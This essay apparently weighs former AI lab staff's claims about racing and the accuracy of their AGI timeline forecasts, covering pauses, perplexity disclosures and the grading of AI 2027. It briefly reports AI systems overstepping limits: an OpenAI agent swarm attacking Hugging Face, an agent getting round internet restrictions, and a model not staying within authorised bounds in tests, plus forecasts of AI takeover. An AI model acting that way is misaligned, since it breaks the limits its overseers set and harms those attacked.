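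Anthropic's own words support the middle stage. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), the company wrote that it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that after training the first Claude in 2022 it had put safety research ahead of a public release. The last stage is less certain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", which is hard to reconcile with finding it desirable. But he also wrote that he had become convinced of the need to slow down only in the last few months, so Zarkesh could be accurately describing the company as it was in the spring.

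### Why stay at the front?

The companies have an answer to this, and Anthropic's is the more developed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls the strategy a "Race to the Top". He says the aim is for a successful company to make careful practices attractive enough for competitors to copy, and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. For example, he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

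The strategy seems to have worked in at least one case. In September, Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with almost as much access as employees, and OpenAI then did the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this an excellent commitment, but adds that neither company has given the evaluators quite the access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to hide. OpenAI's commitment is some evidence against Zarkesh, who thinks the wider strategy has failed because Anthropic has alienated the people it wanted to influence.

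Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic pushes others to build more powerful models by building them itself, even as it pushes them to be careful by setting an example. He doesn't think its standard of care is anywhere near high enough to make this worthwhile. Amodei admits part of this, writing that the approach works better for the leading company but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". That statement is much better evidence coming from the head of Anthropic than it would be in a resignation letter. It supports Zarkesh's claim that Anthropic has sped up the race, but not his view that the effect was significant.

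How much the added competition matters depends on quantities that nobody knows, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without Anthropic, a less careful company would lead, with a 15% risk of disaster. Suppose also that Anthropic's existence gives it an even chance of leading instead, with a 10% risk. The average risk falls to 12.5%, so Anthropic has done some good. But if the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety work and raises each risk by a fifth, to 12% and 18%, the average returns to 15% and the benefit is gone. People who agree on every fact about Anthropic's conduct can therefore disagree about whether it should exist, depending on how much they think its presence speeds up everyone else.

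The argument against a lone pause is that the company could lose its lead. Amodei says that American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A company with a three-month lead that stopped for six months would restart three months behind, if its rivals kept going at the same speed. It would have less influence over what happens next, and its rivals might ignore whatever safety research it had done in the meantime. This is a serious argument for a short pause over a long one, but a weaker argument for never pausing, because a lead doesn't make anyone safer if the company refuses to use it to be more careful.

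### Slower together

Both chief executives now say the industry should slow down. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet. He proposed embedded evaluators, then common limits agreed by companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about what could go wrong, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

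In Part 2 he calls for legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also wants regulators to be able to block models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their abilities, and a waiting period before a company uses a much more capable model to develop the next one. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and to raise those limits as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. They also defend rivalry, writing that "competition drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out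 that labs would set the limits themselves under OpenAI's plan, while Amodei would have the law set them. It also cites criticism that OpenAI doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

These proposals offer some evidence about racing. Nobody can observe how a company would behave without competitors, but a chief executive who asks for a rule that would bind everyone is describing roughly what he would accept if rivals couldn't take advantage. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. That is four to six times as long as Anthropic's own voluntary wait of 14 days after training each new model, which La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes as experimental.

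The comparison is imperfect because the longer wait is for a more dangerous model, one that could build its own successor unaided. Amodei might also want strict rules mainly for companies he trusts less than his own. Still, if Anthropic thinks a longer wait is wise and won't adopt one alone, competition explains the difference. OpenAI makes the same point about itself more openly. According to Diario TI, it argues that without shared standards, a lab that slows down alone can't know whether the others are slowing down too.

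### Faster, but because of whom?

Anthropic has sped up. It let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from AI's help. That explains how Anthropic got faster, but not why it chose to use the help for speed when it could have spent more of it on checking.

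OpenAI released its own evidence on 22 November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ to the token that actually comes next, the loss over $N$ tokens is

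$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

and the perplexity is $e^L$ when the logarithms are natural ones. Pachocki gave a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If those are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as unsure as somebody choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the recent model as somebody choosing between 2.1. The test text was OpenAI's own code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

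The losses fell steeply in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and that the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. He also reports researcher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation. He doesn't mention rivals, which is unsurprising in a technical post. The curve would look the same whether OpenAI bought the computers because it feared Google or because it wanted more customers.

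Release dates don't settle the question either. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. By 19 November, when Anthropic went public, OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-6.2 and Google two new Gemini models, according to a list Mowshowitz published that day. Companies that each release something every few weeks will often do so in the same fortnight by chance, even if it looks like a race. They would also have trained those models well before they knew each other's dates. OpenAI's staff had nine days to test GPT-4o, which shows that a launch date limited the time for testing, but not that OpenAI chose the date because of a rival.

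Insiders were right that the pace rose. It likely rose in response to rivals, given what both companies now say about the difficulty of slowing down alone, but no document yet connects a particular decision to a particular competitor.

OpenAI's publication of the losses is some evidence on the other side. Labs normally treat such figures as trade secrets, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that no other lab's were available. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly where OpenAI stood. Kokotajlo, not a natural ally of his old employer, thanked the company for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" Zarkesh calls the disclosure an olive branch, and he is right that OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. IT之家 reports that he also complains that Amodei's essay gave it a single sentence. He must have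 added that in the update, because the essay came out four days after the letter.

But OpenAI also proposed that the industry use perplexity to set its limits, and Zarkesh warns that the company may expect to benefit from such a system. Pachocki himself acknowledges that labs test on different data and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A lab that relied more on reasoning could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more powerful. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Microsoft's AI chief considers the labs' scores not directly comparable, and that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. So OpenAI has become somewhat less secretive, but its proposal hasn't yet slowed it down.

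### Do the pauses refute the charge?

OpenAI has given up some speed in other ways. It halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed under tighter controls. In September it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, which Altman and Brockman say put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Reuters reported the same month, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

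A company that would do anything to win would not have paused, so Coxon's phrase "racing straight to" superintelligence doesn't fit if taken literally. But the pauses came after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and the September one came after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, according to a Press Trust of India report. Even a company that was racing hard would probably stop after that, if only for legal reasons. The pauses were also fairly short. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 19 November, less than two months after the news that OpenAI had shelved its predecessor. OpenAI may have fixed the problem quickly, or it may have lowered its standards.

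Anthropic's latest delay is more informative, because Amodei says no security incident or credible concern about one prompted it. The company moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. He promises to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by then. Choosing to wait six weeks when its rivals are only a few months behind counts against the charge that the company has to win no matter what.

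Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is unconvinced. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic decides when the work is good enough to resume. It also notes that the delay wasn't new. Anthropic had said on 26 October in its S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the public, that it was delaying pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its models' weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever steals them has the model.

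The delay was probably real, since a false statement to investors in the prospectus would carry legal risk. That strengthens Anthropic's case, but the prospectus also makes the motive less clear. Keeping weights from thieves is a safety measure, because a criminal or a foreign government could misuse a stolen model. It also protects a company's lead, so a firm that wanted only to win might make the same decision.

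It is hard to tell how much harm the delay did. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research has continued, which Amodei says will make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all. By its count, dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and security work and more than a hundred others were following, while La Nación puts the number already moved at more than a hundred. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day for its addition to MSCI's global indexes.

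The Mythos delay is probably better evidence than the pretraining delay, because it affected a finished model. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Rivals apparently used those four months to catch up.

Together, the pauses and delays refute the claim that nothing will slow these companies down. They don't refute the claim that the companies take less care than they would without rivals. In one respect they fit that claim, because both companies describe every delay as a competitive sacrifice, and a company that didn't think of itself as racing would have less reason to count the months a delay takes. A better test would be whether a company keeps up a delay after a rival has overtaken it. Embedded evaluators could help with Tech Trenches' complaint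 about unseen calendars if Anthropic let them read the planning documents from before October.

### Private motives

Zarkesh and Coxon both say that people at Anthropic feel they must stay in front because they don't trust anyone else. Amodei's public position is close to this. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that a leading company has more influence. But he also says that the Race to the Top works to some extent from behind, so he stops short of saying Anthropic has to win. The evidence that people there hold the stronger belief is the word of two former employees, whose accounts are not fully independent. They left within weeks of each other, and Zarkesh wrote eleven weeks after nearly everyone in the industry had read Coxon's thread.

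There is less testimony of this sort about OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki considered racing towards recursive self-improvement risky and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Someone can think a race is dangerous and still take part in it, so this doesn't show what he or Altman believes about winning. Coxon said that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed the stakes. If that is true, money or excitement is a more likely motive there than fear of the wrong company winning.

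Documents can show what a company did and what reasons it gave, and sometimes they show that it gave different reasons to different people. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Management was required to consider what might hurt the business, so the warning doesn't prove an obsession with rivals. Private messages from before the dispute would be better evidence, and Musk's lawsuit revealed some from OpenAI. Until similar messages from Anthropic become public, anyone who wants to know what its leaders really feared has to rely on people who talked to them.

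Those former staff could help by describing specific decisions rather than the mood at the lab. Zarkesh, for example, could say which safety proposal failed because it would have put Anthropic behind, and who else was present. Even then, he would know only what his colleagues said. He also writes in his letter that he thinks he misjudged his own motives for as long as he worked there. If that is common, Amodei could sincerely testify that he never raced and still be wrong.

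## How accurate have former staff been about timelines?

It is too early to say whether former lab staff are good at predicting AGI, because none of their AGI dates had passed by December 2026. By then, the period covered by one older forecast was almost over, and another forecast was detailed enough for people to measure whether events were keeping up with it. Most of the other well-known forecasts don't fall due until 2027 or later.

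### Six forecasts and their wording

Daniel Kokotajlo made two of the forecasts. In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), he imagined how AI would develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), written after he left OpenAI, is a much more detailed story in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who now runs an investment fund, published his long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. That September, William Saunders gave a Senate subcommittee his own estimate (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024).

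Two others are more sceptical. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, doubts that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can reach human-level intelligence at all. He was still saying so in September 2026, according to the French magazine Alliancy.

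| Forecast | Wording | What would count | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | A history "as realistic (to me) as I can currently manage" | Each year's events | End of 2026 | Largely right up to early 2025, by a friend's grading |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | AI that does the work of an AI researcher or engineer | End of 2027 | Open |
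| Saunders, September 2024 | "plausible that an AGI system could be built in as little as three years" | AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | 17 September 2027 | Open |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | 2027 was the "modal (most likely) year" | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | End of 2027 | Open, behind schedule |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade | AI that does almost any valuable job as well as a person | About 2035 | Open |
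| LeCun, repeated September 2026 | Language models won't get there | Human-level intelligence, with no agreed test | No date | Open |

The three definitions differ widely. Aschenbrenner's requires AI to do only one job, though that job might lead to AI doing all the others. Saunders's requires it to do most jobs, and the one from Kokotajlo's team requires it to match the best people in nearly every intellectual field. A system that appeared in late 2027 could easily prove Aschenbrenner right and the other two wrong.

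Saunders and Aschenbrenner both used the word "plausible", which makes their forecasts almost impossible to prove wrong. If September 2027 passes without AGI, Saunders can fairly reply that plausible things often don't happen. He also said "as little as" three years, so that was the short end of his range. At the same hearing, Senator Blumenthal gave a range of "one to three years", with three years as the long end. Neither Saunders nor Aschenbrenner gave a probability, so readers may disagree about how likely "plausible" is, just as the Army captains disagreed about whether "possibly true" meant 40% or 80%.

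LeCun's claim is even harder to disprove. It has no date, and companies now train language models on images and long chains of reasoning, so if one reached human level, he could say it was no longer just a language model.

Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, has since made a forecast with a much closer date. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he predicted in late 2026 that there would be very rapid progress and a potential takeover by AIs within six to twelve months. His prediction about progress can be checked soon, but the word "potential" makes the takeover prediction hard to disprove, as "plausible" does for Saunders's forecast.

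### The best record predates the job

In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast that "he got it all right", then listed some exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI-written propaganda that hadn't materialised. The first two errors were in the opposite direction from what a reader who dismissed the forecast as hype in 2021 would have expected, because events moved faster than he predicted.

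Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, and he wrote before most of 2025 and all of 2026 had happened. Kokotajlo was more modest and expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story. He invited anyone who later held this against him to produce one of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair challenge, since most of his critics had not published any predictions that could be proved wrong.

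A commenter, Thane (2025), asked the better question of whether the best-informed people in 2021 would have found the forecast a bit boring. If so, Kokotajlo deserves credit for joining the right discussions and somewhat less for foresight. But his views can't have been standard even among keen forecasters. In July 2022 Eli Lifland, who later worked with him on *AI 2027*, admitted that he and the crowd had badly underestimated AI's progress on two widely used tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

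Kokotajlo's forecast gives him the most impressive record of any former lab employee, but it is little evidence that inside knowledge improves forecasts. He wrote it at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research group, about a year before OpenAI hired him.

### How AI 2027 marks itself

*AI 2027* contains enough numbers for people to grade it before its main date arrives. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, they calculated how fast reality had moved as a fraction of the scenario's pace. They then grouped the quantities into categories and averaged across the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. They summarised this as roughly 65%.

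Averaging the individual predictions would have given a higher figure, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They decided against this because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which they consider a less central sign of how fast AI is advancing. The choice was sensible, and it is reassuring that people grading their own scenario chose a method that made it look worse.

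The scenario's worst prediction was for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The revenue prediction was closer, with OpenAI's annualised revenue reaching about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. OpenAI's valuation hit $500 billion in October 2025, about four months later than predicted.

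The result for task length depends on which prediction you grade. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes 80% of the time. This horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they originally published, which contained an error. Fixing the error is good practice, but people in April 2025 saw the faulty graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for what the team told the public.

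The scenario has AI taking over coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65% of the speed, that would take 21/0.65, or about 32 months, and happen at the end of 2027. Superintelligence would slip from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they placed both events between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Converting a pace into dates this way assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and is only wrong about their speed. A pace measured in the first year would not predict a stall halfway through.

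They also compared the story with events and judged that most of these predictions were on pace. Companies did release AI agents that few people used much, and coding agents did begin to change programming. But some of the predictions were already true when they published, as they admit, and others were vague. One reader asked how often "frequently updated" meant, and gave that sentence a B or a B minus. The clearest miss was the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which was three to nine months in the story. They estimated the real gap at zero to two months, which is arguably worse news because it means a closer race.

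In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising the pace to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. That range isn't directly comparable with February's estimate because they had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench failure, and the late-2025 compute predictions, most of which had gone well. New data probably explains much of the rise, but measuring how much would require grading both periods on the same list of predictions.

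Their largest error by then was about public attention, because a survey they had chosen in advance showed no increase in how much AI mattered to people. A commenter suggested that this has no bearing on how fast AI improves. Kokotajlo's team agreed that perhaps they should have left it out, and noted that this would have given shorter timelines. They may be right, but forecasters shouldn't decide which of their own predictions to count after seeing the results. The team also conceded that China's government had not combined its AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the story.

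Two outsiders have been harsher. In November 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus announced in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027. He may turn out to be right, but he ruled it out more than two years before the end of 2027. A year later Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal figures from OpenAI and Google on how staff use AI. He found that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could do at 80% success had grown far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

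Naam's criticism is the more serious of the two because the scenario depends on AI doing real research. Kokotajlo's team could answer that they had forecast performance on tidy test problems, not real work. But if those problems are a poor guide to real research, the scenario's time-horizon forecasts could stay accurate even if its central event doesn't happen.

### Dates that moved both ways

Newspapers in several countries reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of the world. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, replied that the reporters had compared two different statistics. The AI 2027 scenario used the mode, the single most likely year, while the newer figures were medians, the dates by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. When a forecast has a long tail of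 late dates, the median falls after the mode, so part of the reported delay was a gap between the two statistics that had existed from the start.

But there was also a real delay. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's dates followed Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, which was 2027. By publication, his median had slipped to 2028. The medians in this table are for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks or, in the early years, something close to that. The April 2026 figures apply the change of about a year and a half that they announced then.

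| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* why they had shortened their forecasts. New models had kept to the faster trend that began in 2024, and Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. He also cut the horizon he thought an AI would need before a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His impression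 of Opus 4.6 therefore accounts for roughly a third of his revision from late 2029 to mid-2028, and measurements account for the rest.

In August the forecasters shortened their timelines slightly and cleared up an ambiguity. Their forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. Some of them had already been assuming this and others hadn't. The condition makes sense for planning, but it gives them an excuse that earlier readers didn't know about. If the labs keep pausing and AGI doesn't arrive by the forecast date, the forecasters can say that the condition wasn't met.

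After METR's report on Anthropic in November, the team shortened its timelines again. Mowshowitz disagreed, putting the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which implies that the team put it higher. A year earlier, Marcus had claimed that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade. That was roughly true when he wrote it, but it soon stopped being true.

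Forecasters ought to revise their dates when the evidence changes, but revisions make their accuracy harder to judge. A person who has said 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2029 can usually point to a past forecast that looks good. A fair grader would choose a date in advance, such as the day of publication, and judge everyone by the forecast they held then.

### What outsiders were saying

Outside forecasts also use different definitions of AGI, some much more demanding. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on other questions). It defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, both assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

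In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI by August 2028. To qualify, a system must pass a short list of tests that includes a school exam and an old video game. Their date for a second question, whose requirements include a robot that can assemble a model car, was October 2032. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, some of whom surely worked at the labs. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, the equivalent date was 2060.

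Kokotajlo's forecast of mid-2029 is about three years earlier than the harder Metaculus question's and two decades earlier than the experts'. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since how well a robot handles a model car has nothing to do with whether AI can do research. But the institute and Kokotajlo define AGI in broadly similar ways, and his version is if anything harder to build, so some of the gap is real disagreement about timelines.

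On forecasts that can already be checked, the outsiders' errors look similar to the insiders'. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey by AI Digest, and people from Kokotajlo's project helped write it. Respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best was 81%. They also predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. *AI 2027* also overestimated the SWE-bench score and slightly underestimated revenue.

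AI companies are insiders too, and one of their forecasts can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined Anthropic's official prediction precisely enough to test and gave it around a 6% chance of coming true. This disagreement is much more useful than most because the two sides are far apart and the outcome will be known within months.

### Scoring a forecast

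Forecasters usually compare records with the Brier score. It takes the probability $p$ that someone gave to an event, and an outcome $o$ that is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose an insider puts the chance of AGI by some date at 60% and an outsider puts it at 20%. If AGI arrives by then, the insider scores (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, and the outsider scores 0.64. If it doesn't, the insider scores 0.36 and the outsider scores 0.04. A single outcome therefore makes one of them look much more accurate, regardless of who had better reasons.

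Scoring forecasters on more questions makes it easier to tell who is better, but the improvement is slow. If one forecaster correctly gives each of 20 independent events a 60% chance and another gives each 50%, the second will still score better about 24% of the time and tie another 16% of the time. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, has a record of 69 forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A reader would need roughly that many forecasts to judge accuracy, but a count of hits and misses doesn't show whether the confidence behind each forecast was justified.

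The six forecasts in the first table fall far short of this. Only one is near its end date, most have no stated probability, and they aren't independent. If AGI arrives in 2027, three of them could come true at once, but that would count as one success. The forecasts also became famous partly because they were bold, and the table leaves out former staff who quietly expected little by 2027.

### Did working at a lab help?

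The closest thing to a test is how Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI has changed. In early 2020 it was around 2050, and by August 2021, before he had worked at OpenAI, it was 2029. His time there moved it only two years earlier, to 2027. Part of the reason may have been GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released the following March. According to a commenter on his team's update, by August 2026 his median was less than two and a half years away, which puts it back at about 2029 or slightly earlier. If AGI arrives in 2029 rather than 2027, the forecast he made before joining OpenAI will have been more accurate than the one he made there.

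Lifland, whose background is in forecasting and not at a lab, initially forecast a date three decades later than Kokotajlo, who went on to join a lab. The gap between their forecasts has since shrunk to four years, with Lifland's still the later one. Some of the evidence has supported Kokotajlo's earlier date, but Lifland attributes his move from 2038 to 2035 partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines, so the two forecasts aren't independent.

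Lab staff do see models early. Coxon tried Q* in late 2023, and OpenAI announced the finished version, o1, about ten months later, in September 2024. OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it, and Anthropic held Mythos back for about four. The gap can be much shorter for ordinary updates. One reader of the *AI 2027* grading guessed that the public was getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies' own staff. Staff therefore probably see a model one to ten months before the public does, most often about half a year before.

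Half a year of advance knowledge covers only a sixth of a three-year forecast. The rest is extrapolation, which outsiders can also do. This is one reason an insider's long-range forecast should change a listener's view only a little.

The advantage of inside knowledge is also temporary. If a researcher resigns knowing about a model that is six months from release, six months later they know roughly what everyone else knows. Aschenbrenner published within two months of losing his job. Saunders testified about seven months after leaving, and the only technical progress he cited was o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. *AI 2027*, which lists "experience at OpenAI" among its sources, came out a year after Kokotajlo left. Karpathy had been gone for about 20 months when he gave his estimate. Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that within weeks Karpathy was describing new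 coding agents as a "powerful alien tool". He had learned this from a product that anybody could buy. His tone had changed strikingly, though he was talking about programming and didn't withdraw his estimate of a decade.

Other knowledge probably lasts longer. Someone who knows which research approaches had failed, or how much computing power a lab had on order, might have an advantage for a year or two, and someone who knows how the executives make decisions might keep it until the executives change. These are guesses, since nobody has measured how long such advantages last.

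Current staff's beliefs are also some evidence about timelines. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that company researchers they respect kept predicting automated AI research sooner than they themselves did, in private as well as in public. They gave this only a little weight. They reasonably argued that if nobody at the labs expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some staff expecting it is weak evidence in its favour.

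The reaction to METR's November report suggests that forecasters value inside information highly when an outsider has collected it. Several immediately shortened their timelines. Mowshowitz was exasperated, and asked whether people had really needed three visitors from METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves for months. But the forecasters were right to give METR's report more weight, because a claim from an evaluator with access to a company's data is better evidence than the same claim from the company, which has shares to sell.

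### What the companies measured

Coxon wrote that the labs were heading "straight to self-improving superintelligence". The labs have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI already does, and the best known is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. In a September 2026 post, the company said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

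These findings are compatible, because speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time (a made-up figure). In an April survey that Lifland and colleagues cite, Anthropic's staff estimated that they coded four times as fast on average. The whole job would then go 1/(0.5 + 0.125), or 1.6, times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's overall speed, because they would still have to decide which experiments to try and wait for them to run.

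Two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This may not be a contradiction, because METR was looking at well-specified tasks over a full year, and Anthropic may have sped up during the autumn. In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's estimate is close to that figure, but even if it is right, it measures something different, because METR credited AI with only part of the gain and compared Anthropic with the previous year, not with a lab that used no AI.

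Lifland and colleagues used the coding figures to build a simple forecast. If $U$ is the speed-up today, they assume that $U - 1$ doubles at a steady rate of once every $d$ months. The time until AI can replace all of a company's programmers, which Kokotajlo takes to need a speed-up of 20, is then

$$t = d \,\log_2 \frac{20 - 1}{U - 1}$$

Kokotajlo believes that today's speed-up is 2 and that it doubles every five months, which gives 21 months from August 2026, or about May 2028. Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at 4. With that figure and the doubling time of three and a half months that Kokotajlo's team derived from their surveys, the answer is nine months, or May 2027. He treats 1.04, the bottom of the range from a METR experiment, as roughly the lowest credible value for today's speed-up. With that value and his own doubling time, the date moves to the spring of 2030. Most of this three-year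 spread comes from disagreement about today's speed-up. People at the labs ought to be able to settle that, but they are surprisingly bad at judging it. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI.

That trial also complicated the grading of *AI 2027*. After the trial came out, Kokotajlo's team lowered its estimate of how much AI had helped in early 2025, so progress since then looked behind schedule. A comment on the AI Futures Project site says this was arguably too harsh, because the year still brought real improvement from a lower starting point.

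OpenAI and Google have made weaker statements. In the blog post *2027*, therandomarchivist reports that OpenAI rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" for AI self-improvement in November. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, that means the model helps about as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such a model would be remarkable, but far from able to improve itself unaided. The same post quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement, but he gave no figure for how fast this was happening.

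Naam had to leave Anthropic mostly out of his comparison because it hadn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's on the tasks its staff hand over to AI. If Anthropic published monthly data on how long those tasks are and how often Claude finishes them, outsiders could check whether the 26% consists of long projects or many short tasks.

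## Who speaks, who stays silent, and what do they stand to gain?

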